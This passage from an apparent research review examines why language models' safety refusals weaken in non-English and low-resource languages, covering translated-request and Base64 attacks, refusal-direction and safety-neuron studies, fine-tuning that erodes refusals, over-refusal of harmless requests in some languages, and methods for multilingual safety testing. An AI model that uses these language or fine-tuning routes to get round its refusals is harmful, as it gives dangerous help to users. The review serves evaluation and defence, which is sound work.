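Actual danger may peak earlier, in languages that Olmo knows better. In the tests by Enevoldsen and colleagues, this version of Olmo solved only 19.3% of school math problems in Estonian, its worst language. Yet it gave unsafe answers to 20.4% of the translated requests in Estonian, well above its average. A model that usually fails at school math in a language is unlikely to give reliable instructions for anything complicated in that language, although it might still write a convincing insult or false rumour.

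Apertus 70B has a similar peak, but in different languages. Its HarmBench rate was 5.3% on the English templates, 24.0% in Hungarian and 7.1% in Zulu. For some other models, the rate was highest among the rarest languages tested. In Yoruba, Llama 3.3 70B reached 16.0% and Apertus 1.5 8B reached 15.5%. Even the two most robust models had their highest rates in Zulu, at 1.2% for Qwen3.5 27B and 3.1% for GPT-oss-20b. If these models have a peak, it must be in languages rarer than those tested, or in rare languages that the test omits.

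The prediction also implies that a larger model in the same family could be safer in one language and less safe in another. Atil and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5 fit this. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters cut the rate of unsafe answers in Bengali from 44.5% to 15.5%, but raised it in Swahili from 17.0% to 39.5%. The smaller model may have been too weak in Swahili to give harmful answers often, while the larger one may have understood the requests but not learned to refuse them. On the AdvBench requests, the rate also fell in Bengali and rose in Swahili, though the rise was smaller.

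### Intended scope, safety effort or size

Olmo 3.1 32B, the two original Apertus models, and smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B still have a clear gap between English and other languages. Gemma 4 has a gap for prompts that contain jailbreak tricks, Apertus 1.5 8B has one mostly in rare languages, and Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-oss-20b have almost none. These comparisons don't include the strongest commercial models of late 2026.

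A developer's intended scope predicts some of these differences. Llama 3.3 supports English and seven other languages. On the translated HarmBench requests, it gave unsafe answers an average of 2.6% of the time in those seven and 5.6% in the 52 unsupported languages. In Atil and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 9.3% in the three supported languages they tested and 38.9% in the seven unsupported ones. We would expect such gaps if Meta concentrated its safety work on the languages it supports.

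But the averages combine unsupported languages with very different rates. Llama 3.3's rate was 14.5% in Japanese and 0.4% in Dutch, neither of which Meta supports. The Dutch result is less impressive because the model also refused 27.8% of harmless requests in Dutch, compared with 0.7% in Japanese. Llama's threshold for refusing seems to differ by language, with no obvious connection to Meta's list of supported languages. English, which Meta supports, was also among the model's less safe languages.

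A gap does not require unplanned languages either. Olmo's developers tried to filter their web data for English, so nearly everything it learned of other languages was outside its intended scope. The Apertus developers meant their models to be multilingual, yet Apertus 70B had almost the same rate as Olmo on translated requests. Qwen3.5 is also multilingual but has no gap. Olmo and Apertus both have weaker refusals outside English, whether or not their developers planned for those languages.

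Model size does not explain the differences in safety well. Qwen3.5, with 27 billion parameters, was much safer than either of the 70-billion-parameter models. Within families, the average rate fell with size for Olmo, from 21.5% at 7 billion parameters to 13.7% at 32 billion, but rose for Apertus, from 10.1% at 8 billion to 13.0% at 70 billion.

Safety effort is the explanation that best fits the evidence. When the MSafeTemp researchers gave the smaller Olmo model more multilingual safety training, its rate of unsafe answers fell from 21.5% to 2.9%, although it had already learned the languages and its size had not changed. The newer 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus also gave fewer unsafe answers in translation than the older one, 1.9% compared with 10.1%. That comparison is weaker evidence because the developers changed more than the safety training, and the newer version refuses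 25.1% of harmless requests, up from 10.2%.

The evidence is also weaker for the models that do best. Neither Alibaba nor OpenAI has published the safety training data for Qwen3.5 or GPT-oss-20b, so outsiders can't tell whether the developers trained the models to refuse in dozens of languages or trained them in a few and the refusals carried over to the rest.

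## How refusals carry over from one language to another

Models seem to use much the same internal mechanism to refuse in every language, but in some languages a harmful request often fails to trigger it. If refusals learned in English carried over fully to every other language, off-scope languages would pose little danger, however much text in them reached the training data. Researchers have tested how far refusals carry over by examining the internals of open-weight models and by running their own safety training with some languages left out.

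### The refusal direction

While a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers, known as activations, that represents the text so far. One can picture each list as a point in space. Suppose *H* is a set of harmful prompts that the model refuses, *B* is a set of harmless prompts that it answers, and *h*(*x*) is the point for prompt *x* at one chosen layer, just before the answer begins. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

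$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

The result is a vector that points from the prompts the model answers to the prompts it refuses. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that adding this vector to a chat model's activations made the model refuse harmless instructions.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, machine-translated English prompts into 13 other languages and calculated a refusal direction for each language from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. The directions were nearly parallel and largely interchangeable. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B's activations cut its compliance with harmful requests to 0% in most languages, and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba, a West African language. Directions from German and Thai worked about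 as well, so the effect is not specific to the English direction.

When Wang and colleagues calculated each language's refusal direction, they left out harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse in that language. Their result therefore shows that refusals, when they happen, take the same internal form in different languages. How often they happened varied widely. Of 572 harmful prompts per language, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba.

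### Why a shared direction is not enough

An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose a model represents each prompt with two numbers instead of thousands. In English, harmful prompts average (5, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1), so the refusal direction, which is the difference between them, is (4, 0). In another language the averages are (2.5, 6) and (1.5, 6), and the difference is (1, 0), which points the same way but is a quarter as long. If the model refuses whenever the first number is above 3, it will refuse a typical harmful request in English and answer the same request in the other language.

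Wang and colleagues measured how well each model's activations separated harmful from harmless prompts, using a statistic called the silhouette score. For each prompt, let *a* be its average distance from prompts of its own kind and *b* its average distance from prompts of the other kind. The score is the average of

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,\,b)}$$

A score near 1 means the two groups are distinct, and a score near 0 means they overlap. The table compares the scores with the percentage of harmful prompts each model complied with.

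| Language | Llama 3.1 8B: separation | Llama 3.1 8B: complied (%) | Gemma 2 9B: separation | Gemma 2 9B: complied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.496 | 1.9 | 0.306 | 0.4 |
| German | 0.218 | 3.5 | 0.288 | 1.4 |
| Chinese | 0.227 | 11.9 | 0.283 | 3.1 |
| Thai | 0.241 | 10.0 | 0.276 | 4.5 |
| Yoruba | 0.317 | 82.9 | 0.230 | 56.6 |

Gemma's results fit the explanation perfectly, since compliance rises as separation falls, but Llama's do not. In Llama, German has the lowest separation of the five languages, yet the model was almost as safe in German as in English. Yoruba has the second-highest separation and by far the highest compliance. Wang and colleagues suggest that Llama's harmful Yoruba prompts form a tight group that still lies close to the harmless ones, which would raise the separation score, but this doesn't explain the German result.

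Individual prompts provide better evidence than the averages. The harmful prompts that the models failed to refuse had activations between those of refused prompts and those of harmless ones. When the researchers shifted these activations towards the refused group, the models refused nearly all these prompts. A model can evidently refuse a request in Korean or Thai, but it fails to when the request doesn't register as harmful enough.

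The amount of text in a language does not by itself explain how well refusals carry over to it. Korean has a larger share of Common Crawl than Arabic, but Llama 3.1 8B complied with harmful requests almost five times as often in Korean. All three of the 7- to 9-billion-parameter models in the comparison did worse in Korean than in any other language except Yoruba.

### Shared layers and shared neurons

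Other researchers have tried to locate the mechanisms that languages share within a model. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, studied whole layers by giving models the same questions in several languages and checking whether the activations grouped by language or by meaning. The activations grouped by language in the early and late layers but by meaning in the middle layers, where a question in Swahili lay near the same question in English. Yang and colleagues call the layer where meaning dominates most the "semantic bottleneck".

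They then trained a small classifier to recognize harmful requests from the activations at that layer, using only English, Chinese and Korean examples, and tested it in Swahili. Its accuracy depended on how well the underlying model scored on a general knowledge test in Swahili. Across the Qwen2.5 models, the relationship closely followed

$$\text{safety accuracy} = c\,\big(1 - a\,e^{-b \,\times\, \text{knowledge score}}\big)$$

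where *a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted to the data. Accuracy climbs quickly at first and then levels off towards *c*. A curve with three adjustable constants will fit a few models from one family rather easily, so the exact shape means little. Yang and colleagues report similar patterns for Qwen3 and for other languages, however, and the general point is plausible. A model can't apply what it learned about harm in English to a Swahili request that it doesn't understand.

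Two other studies looked for safety neurons, where a neuron is a single unit within a layer. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) searched the parts of Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B that pass information between words. For each language, they classed neurons as safety neurons if they mattered for 802 jailbreak prompts paired with refusals but not for 1,000 ordinary exchanges. Fewer than 0.3% of neurons were safety neurons in both English and the other language. The models tended to be safer in languages that shared more safety neurons with English.

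In *Safety Kernel*, Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026) ranked neurons separately in English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali, rather than using English as the reference point. They kept the neurons that were among the top 5,000 in all six languages. In Qwen3-8B, this left roughly 1,050 neurons, about a fifth of each language's set. Six random sets of 5,000 would almost certainly have no neurons in common.

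Both teams confirmed that the neurons matter by interfering with them and measuring the attack success rate. Their results differ on how much of a model's safety the shared neurons account for. In Xie and colleagues' study, interfering with only the shared neurons had almost 90% of the effect of interfering with each language's full set. In Zhang and colleagues' study, it had between about a sixth and a third of the effect, depending on the model. (The comparison is rough because one of their averages includes English and the other doesn't.) Zhang and colleagues conclude that other languages rely strictly on the neurons they share with English, but the dependence appears looser from these numbers.

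The teams also searched different parts of the model. Xie and colleagues examined the feed-forward blocks, which process each word's activations separately, so the two sets of neurons can't be the same. Neither set can be the only one responsible for safety. The studies share authors, so they are not fully independent.

In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) compared weights instead of neurons. They identified the 20% of Qwen2 7B's weights most relevant to safety in each language. The English set overlapped with the other languages' sets by 62% (Arabic) to 91% (Italian). It overlapped by 36% with the weights most relevant to harmless English instructions, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

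These methods identify different parts of the model, of different sizes, but all show substantial sharing between languages. This is evidence against an extreme version of the second premise, in which a model learns refusals separately for each language. A weaker version could still be true, because the sharing is uneven across languages.

### Training with some languages left out

To test the premise directly, Yang and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B further safety training in English, Chinese and Korean only, using several standard methods, and then tested the models in other languages. The table shows attack success rates on MultiJail in percent. KTO is related to DPO but uses single answers labelled good or bad instead of pairs of answers.

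| Model | Language, absent from the new training | Before | After SFT | After DPO | After KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Thai | 17 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Bengali | 39 | 16 | 15 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Swahili | 46 | 38 | 19 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Thai | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Bengali | 27 | 13 | 15 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Swahili | 56 | 51 | 47 | 57 |

Refusals carried over almost completely to Thai and about halfway or better to Bengali. In Swahili, the result depended on the model. DPO and KTO cut Llama's rate by more than half, but Qwen's hardly moved, even though the same training had brought its rate in English down to between 0% and 2%. The choice of method mattered too, since plain fine-tuning on example answers did much less for Llama in Swahili than DPO did. (Yang and colleagues' own method, which they designed to spread refusals across languages, brought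 Qwen's rate in Swahili down to 13%.)

Training in English alone gave more erratic results. Zhang and colleagues tried it on three models and averaged the attack success rate over several languages. On one benchmark, the average fell from 30.2% to 7.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 15.6% to 12.2% for Qwen3-8B, but rose from 7.8% to 42.9% for Gemma 2 9B. Adding other languages made the results more reliable, even for a language that was not in the training data. When the researchers left only Bengali out of a multilingual training set, Llama's attack success rate in Bengali fell from 65.7% to 12.8% on one benchmark and from 72.9% to 15.2% on another.

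The individual figures may be unreliable because the paper's tables contain several apparent copying errors, including results for different models that match to two decimal places. The larger pattern agrees with Yang and colleagues' results, in which refusals often carry over, but unevenly.

### Whether the difficulty starts in pretraining

If a model refuses harmful prompts less reliably in one language after safety training, the cause could be too few safety examples or too little pretraining text in that language. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these two causes in *The Language Barrier*. They first gave GPT-4 harmful prompts translated into nine high-resource and nine low-resource languages. Among the responses that either complied or refused, 0% to 2% were harmful in the high-resource languages and 25% to 38% in the low-resource ones.

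Because GPT-4's training data is secret, the researchers trained the Llama 2 7B base model themselves. They translated one English safety dataset into four other high-resource languages and five low-resource ones, so every language had the same examples. They used the data for supervised fine-tuning and for RLHF. The table shows the average harmful rate in percent, with Meta's own chat version for comparison.

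| Version of Llama 2 7B | High-resource | Low-resource | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.4 | 80.4 | 3.0 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 57.4 | 70.6 | 13.2 |
| After supervised fine-tuning and RLHF | 66.0 | 78.0 | 12.0 |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 | 21.4 |

The base model was about equally unsafe in both groups of languages, and the gap opened during safety training. The researchers trained their own two versions on balanced data, so a shortage of safety examples can't explain the gap in those. The reward model's accuracy may help explain it. The reward model picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, which is no better than chance. If it can't recognize a good answer in a language such as Igbo, RLHF can't use it to teach a model to refuse in that language.

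Shen and colleagues attribute the problem to a lack of low-resource text in pretraining. To check, they repeated the fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on multilingual text. ALMA's harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than Llama 2's in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between the two groups stayed at 13.2 points. This is poor support for the explanation, although the extra pretraining may have been too small or covered the wrong languages.

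Safety data in the right languages can also work much better than this, as it did for the smaller Olmo model in *How I Aligned Your Model*. Llama 2 7B is an old model that handles many languages poorly, so Shen and colleagues' result may reflect a limit that newer models no longer have.

If pretraining text does help refusals carry over, training on text in a language outside the model's intended scope has two opposite effects. More Swahili text, for example, makes a model's harmful answers in Swahili more useful, but also makes refusals learned in English more likely to work in Swahili. A developer who removed most but not all of the Swahili text could end up with a model that understands enough Swahili to answer harmful requests but not enough to recognize that they are harmful.

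### Harmless fine-tuning on a new language

Off-scope data can also enter a model after its safety training. A company might fine-tune an open-weight chat model to serve customers in another language, as Meta's terms allow. In *Tongue-Tied*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) tested whether such fine-tuning weakens refusals when all the new data is harmless.

The researchers chose Newari, a language of Nepal with few speakers and very little text online, and machine-translated 52,000 ordinary instructions and answers into it. They also invented two languages: a scrambled form of Newari that shares no words with related languages, and English in a substitute alphabet. They fine-tuned a small Llama 3 chat model on each using LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights. For two more versions, they turned 10% of the data into translations between English and the new language.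 GPT-4o then judged each model's answers to 100 harmful requests.

| Fine-tuning data | Unsafe answers in English (%) | Unsafe answers in the new language (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Newari | 32 | 44 |
| Scrambled Newari | 28 | 65 |
| English in a substitute alphabet | 32 | 59 |
| Newari with translations | 44 | 49 |
| Scrambled Newari with translations | 42 | 67 |

The models gave more unsafe answers in the new languages than in English. A GPT-4o model fine-tuned on 4,000 harmless examples did too, with 31% of its answers unsafe in the new language and 7% in English.

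Upadhayay and Behzadan don't report how the original Llama model did on these requests, so the table can't show how much of the unsafe behaviour came from the fine-tuning. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* tested unmodified chat models on 100 harmful English requests from the same benchmark, JailbreakBench, and found that they refused nearly all of them. A rate of about 30% in English therefore probably reflects damage from the fine-tuning.

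The researchers also measured the probability of English words in the model's last layers. It was higher for safe answers than for unsafe ones, which they take as evidence that safety depends on English. However, the models trained with translations had both higher English probabilities and more unsafe answers, so higher English probabilities don't always go with safer answers.

A more serious gap is that Upadhayay and Behzadan did not fine-tune a model on the same 52,000 instructions in English as a control. Without that comparison, their results can't show whether the new language caused the damage or whether any fine-tuning would have done it.

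### The new language or fine-tuning itself

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when it doesn't introduce a new language. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), attacks on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B succeeded more often after the models were fine-tuned on harmless data for math, code and sentiment analysis. The new language therefore can't fully explain the weakened refusals in *Tongue-Tied*, though it may have made the damage worse.

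In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) ran the missing comparison for more common languages. They wrote 1,000 harmless English examples with the help of a language model, translated them into eight languages, including Spanish and Irish, and fine-tuned six small models on each version. They repeated every run with three random seeds. They then tested each fine-tuned model on 440 harmful requests, both in English and in the language of fine-tuning, using translations that native speakers had checked.

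In two thirds of cases, fine-tuning and testing a model in another language raised its compliance with harmful requests more than doing both in English. After training in Portuguese, Gemma 3 4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before, while the English version of the training had almost no effect on its safety in English. But after fine-tuning, Qwen3 0.6B complied with fewer harmful requests in every language except Chinese, perhaps because the training had damaged the model in general.

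The language of the new data therefore matters, but a developer could not predict its effect from a list of languages. The models already knew these languages to some degree, so the study does not test a language as unfamiliar as Newari.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even in languages that the fine-tuning data doesn't contain. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a 3.35-billion-parameter multilingual model, on 1,800 harmless examples split equally among English, Korean and Chinese. They registered their main predictions in advance and ran the training with three random seeds. On 291 harmful prompts, the share of Korean answers flagged by the guard model Qwen3Guard rose from 5.2% to 17.9%. The share rose by 4.4 percentage points in Chinese and by 8 to 12 points in Thai, Javanese and Vietnamese, none of which was in the fine-tuning data.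 It showed no detectable change in English, so retesting the model only in English would have missed the problem.

Another experiment replaced most of the Korean examples with extra English and Chinese ones and dropped the rest. The Korean rate still rose to about 18%.

The Swahili results show why it helps to count refusals as well as harmful answers. After the fine-tuning, the model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 9.3 points in Swahili, about the same drop as in Korean, but the share of answers flagged as harmful barely changed. The model may have been too weak in Swahili to give harmful help even when it didn't refuse. The guard was also less reliable in Swahili, so it may have missed some harmful answers.

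Part of the Korean rise came from the guard rather than the model. Three native speakers from outside the team read the Korean answers from one of the runs without knowing which model had written them. They found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, compared with the guard's 14.1 on the same run. One author had found no clear rise in three earlier readings. The guard's flag rate for Korean answers to harmless prompts was also 5.5 points higher for the fine-tuned model. The damage seems real, but smaller than the guard measured.

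Nikkumbh and colleagues also tested random weight changes as large as those from fine-tuning. These had no detectable effect on the Korean rate, so the effect of fine-tuning depended on what the model learned, not just on how far its weights moved.

A shared safety mechanism would explain how English and Chinese examples can weaken refusals in Korean. Poppi and colleagues found a stronger effect of this kind with deliberately harmful data. After they fine-tuned Qwen2 7B on harmful English examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 51% in English, from 0% to 49% in Chinese and from 9% to 40% in Bengali. These results confirm that training in one language can weaken refusals in others, though they are limited evidence about harmless data.

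Fine-tuning a model on another language does not always weaken its refusals. Poppi and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B that a member of the public had fine-tuned on Turkish instructions. This version gave harmful answers to 2.9% of requests in Turkish and 0.9% in English, compared with 1.3% in English for the original model.

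## Testing a model outside its declared scope

Developers have to test a model to find out where its refusals will fail, because neither the list of supported languages nor the amount of training text in each language reliably predicts this. Sending thousands of harmful requests in every language would be very expensive, so it makes sense to first find out which languages and formats the model can use at all.

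### The procedure

1. List the languages and formats that users could send, including unsupported ones. If the training data is available, a language classifier can suggest candidates.
2. Give the model harmless tasks in each of them and in English.
3. Keep every language and format in which the model does clearly better than guessing.
4. Send the same harmful requests in English and in everything still on the list, together with harmless look-alikes.
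5. Score each answer for refusal and for usefulness, and have people who read the language check a sample of the scores.
6. Compare the results with English, one request at a time.

Here is an invented example of the first three steps. The harmless tasks are multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing gives 25%.

| Input | Correct answers (%) | Test for safety? |
|---|---|---|
| English | 91 | Yes, for comparison |
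| Indonesian | 82 | Yes |
| Swahili | 58 | Yes |
| English in Base64 | 44 | Yes |
| Hmong | 27 | Not yet |

There is no agreed cut-off for how capable a model must be in a language or encoding before it goes on the list. Swahili and Base64 belong there because a model that is right about half the time can still help an attacker who asks repeatedly or checks the answers. Hmong comes off for now, but the developer should first try a few other prompts, since PaLM translated much better once researchers changed the labels in the prompt. The next version of the model also needs a new ability test.

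The comparison with English shows whether the language matters. If a model gives unsafe answers to 6% of requests in Indonesian and 6% in English, its safety training is weak in general. The English requests should go through the same rewriting as the translated ones, because rewording alone can change the result.

This procedure finds weaknesses but doesn't show whether off-scope data caused them, which would take comparison models trained without that data.

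### What counts as success

The easiest way to score an attack is to check whether the model refused, which software can do by searching the answer for phrases such as "I cannot". The StrongREJECT rule of Souly and colleagues instead measures how much help an answer gives. A language model acts as the judge. It decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

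$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

where *refused* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model answers a harmful request in Swahili, and the judge rates the answer 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness. These ratings are rescaled to 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is their average, 0.5. A refusal scores 0, and so does a garbled answer that gets the lowest rating on both scales.

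The average score over many requests estimates *c* × *q*, the measure of risk from the general argument. If a model complies with 40 of 100 requests and those 40 answers have an average quality of 0.3, the average score is 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.12. A tester who counted only refusals would report an attack success rate of 40%.

To compare automated scoring with human judgment, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 responses to jailbreak attempts. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overestimated the human ratings by an average of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for StrongREJECT. The phrase search also ranked jailbreak methods badly. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking correlated with the human one at −0.39, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT. A yes-or-no classifier from HarmBench did nearly as well as StrongREJECT (0.82), so a judge doesn't need a graded scale as long as it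 checks whether the response actually helps.

The phrase search went wrong partly because the jailbreaks that best suppress refusals also tend to make a model less capable. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model without safety training that would answer harmful requests even without a jailbreak. They also applied the jailbreaks to harmless exam questions given to GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that produced the fewest refusals in safety-trained models tended to produce worse answers.

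Scores from different versions of StrongREJECT are not always comparable. Inspect Evals' *StrongREJECT*, a version from the UK AI Security Institute, uses the same formula but gives a range of 0 to 5, which suggests it doesn't rescale the ratings. If so, the Swahili answer would score 3 out of 5 instead of 0.5 out of 1, and a useless answer that wasn't a refusal would score 1 instead of 0.

Grading for usefulness also can't distinguish a model that is unable to do a task from one that refuses. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on requests that included copyrighted song lyrics. The model reproduced lyrics in English, which counted as unsafe, but it looked safer in Yoruba only because it could not write fluent lyrics in that language. Gaikwad excluded the lyrics requests from the results. The ability test in step 2 is meant to catch this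 problem. It works best when the harmless tasks resemble the harmful ones, because a model that can answer multiple-choice questions in Yoruba may still be unable to write a song.

### Comparing a language with English

The rest of Gaikwad's experiment produced small numbers. It used 75 requests from HarmBench, of which 50 were plain ("standard") and 25 came with accompanying text ("contextual"). A translation program put them into five other languages, and Llama Guard 3 1B, a small guard model, judged the answers. The test took about two hours on a laptop. The table shows the number of unsafe answers.

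| Language | Standard (of 50) | Contextual (of 25) | Total (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Zero unsafe answers in English doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 75 safe answers in a row is (1 − *p*) to the power of 75. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably likely:

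$$(1-p)^{75} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 3.9\%$$

If a model gives no unsafe answers in a test, dividing 3 by the number of requests gives an approximate 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of unsafe answers. A developer who wants to show that the rate is below 1% therefore needs about 300 requests without an unsafe answer.

In the other five languages together, the model gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests, or 9.3%. Gaikwad used Fisher's exact test to calculate how likely such a split would be if language made no difference, and got a probability of 0.0013. The test assumes that all the requests are independent, but the 375 are the same 75 requests in five languages, and a request that gets an unsafe answer in Hindi may well get one in Bengali. The 35 unsafe answers could have come from 35 different requests or, given the counts in the table, from as few as 10.

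This makes the 9.3% less certain than it looks. If ρ is the correlation between results for the same request in different languages, the 375 requests carry about as much information as

$$\frac{375}{1 + 4\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ at 0, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way. With ρ at 0.5, there are effectively 125 requests and the margin is about 5 points. If every request either succeeded in all five languages or failed in all five, there would be effectively 75, with a margin of nearly 7 points. Adding a sixth language would help much less than adding new requests.

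The evidence for a difference between English and the other languages is stronger. If language made no difference and a request received one unsafe answer across the six languages, the chance that this answer was not in English would be 5/6. For 35 such requests, the chance that none of the unsafe answers was in English would be (5/6)³⁵, or about 0.0017. That chance would be even smaller if the 35 unsafe answers came from fewer requests. Using the same requests in every language therefore weakens the estimate of the overall rate but helps when comparing languages.

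The size of the gap is much more doubtful, mostly for reasons other than chance. On the standard requests in Bengali, Gaikwad found a rate of 8%, while Atil and colleagues had found 54% for the same model on requests from the same benchmark. Such a large difference between the two studies suggests that the translations, the judge or both affected the results.

### Translation errors

A bad translation can make a model look safer or less safe than it is. If the translation is unintelligible, the model can't carry out the harmful request. If the translation loses the word that made the request dangerous, the model may answer an innocent question, and a judge that compares the answer with the original English request might count the answer as harmful.

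Gaikwad considers the machine-translated results a lower bound, because other researchers found that guard models did much worse once prompts were fully adapted to African languages. But translation errors could also make the results too high. As a partial check, Gaikwad kept only the requests on which two translation programs roughly agreed, and the rate for each language changed by at most 2.4 points. Two programs can make the same mistake, though, so this doesn't replace review by a native speaker.

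*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government bodies from several countries that used native speakers. It reports that machine translation often confused Cantonese with Mandarin and needed heavy correction. Some translated prompts also kept foreign names, and the resulting mix of languages made the test less effective.

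One recommendation is to adapt prompts to each culture. But a request rewritten for Kenya is no longer the same as the English one, so any difference in the answers may come from the rewriting. A developer could use two sets of requests, one translated as closely as possible for comparison with English and one written from scratch by speakers of the language.

### Judges that read the language poorly

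Vij and colleagues had a language model judge every answer and had people check its labels. In six of the ten languages, people disagreed with more than 5% of the labels they checked. The rate was 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin Chinese, and between 6.7% and 8.9% in Korean, French and Farsi.

Japanese had the highest rate and Swahili was below 5%, so the rarity of a language does not alone explain the problem. The most common cause was an answer that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information. In many such cases the judge accepted the answer and the human did not. In one example, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of someone else's hair. The model advised consulting a lawyer but also explained what the test would need.

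Disagreement matters most when it differs between languages. Let *p* be the true share of unsafe answers, *s* the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and *f* the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is

$$\text{measured} = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers 10% of the time in both English and Swahili, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers in both. If it catches 90% of unsafe answers in English but only 50% in Swahili, the measured rates are 9.9% and 5.9%, and the model appears to be safer in Swahili. If Swahili speakers label a sample of the answers, the tester can estimate *s* and *f* and solve for *p*:

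$$p = \frac{\text{measured} - f}{s - f}$$

Gaikwad had no such sample. Llama Guard 3 doesn't support Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba or Tagalog, so it may have missed many unsafe answers in those languages. Gaikwad also notes that the Yoruba rate on contextual requests is based on six labels that no Yoruba speaker has checked.

Specialized moderation systems have similar trouble. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems in eleven languages, ranging from a keyword list to two current multilingual guard models. The test messages came in harmful and harmless versions with similar wording, such as a slur used as an insult and the same slur used with pride by the group it refers to. The systems were less accurate than a native speaker in 51 of the 55 system-language combinations. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages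 but remained close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters.

These were hateful messages rather than a chatbot's answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about judges. They suggest that a newer judge won't necessarily do better in the languages where the old one was weakest. Sabadin and colleagues also point out that a system can appear to treat a language fairly if testers report only how often it flags harmless text. A judge that performs very poorly in a language may flag very little text in it, harmful or not.

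### Harms and languages that benchmarks leave out

Translating an English test set can only reveal harms that someone thought to include in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, describes a 2025 study by Inuwa-Dutse in which OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b, answering in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. The same model gave almost no unsafe answers in the 60-language MSafeTemp test. It had learned to refuse translated requests for dangerous help, but a question about a local product doesn't look like a dangerous request, and the right response is correct information instead of a refusal.

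A request can also be harmful in one country and harmless in another. One prompt that Vij and colleagues used to test for copyright violations involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team that judged the Cantonese answers noted that the poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so helping the user was legal there.

Gaikwad argues that no amount of automated testing can find a harm that is missing from the list of harms to test for, and compares this with the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood. Manufacturers calibrated it mostly on people with light skin. Decades later, researchers found that it missed dangerously low oxygen levels nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. The calibration was sound for the people it was based on, and more of the same testing would not have revealed the problem. Gaikwad concludes that AI developers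 need testers from the places where people will use the model, and that every benchmark should state which languages, legal systems and settings it leaves out.

The argument is convincing, but Gaikwad's experiment doesn't test it. The experiment used a translation of an existing list of English harms, and an automated process on a laptop found the gap. This result shows that developers should run their existing tests in more languages. The Hausa case is better evidence that the list is incomplete.

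Most languages have no safety benchmark. The multilingual benchmarks that Lemofouet and colleagues describe mostly cover 10 to 17 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. For African languages, they discuss only three benchmarks: one on refusals in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, one based on safety policies for African settings, and one mainly about truthfulness. They considered only studies in English and may have missed some local work.

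In *AlbanianLLMSafety*, Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj (2026) present 2,951 short prompts written directly in Albanian, which they believe form the first safety test set made for the language. Albanian is useful to test because it was one of the languages in which Olmo 3.1 32B gave the most unsafe answers. But the prompts are in Standard Albanian, and Zaghouani and colleagues warn that people often express harmful ideas in slang or in the Gheg and Tosk dialects, which the set does not systematically cover.

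### Who runs these tests, and in which languages

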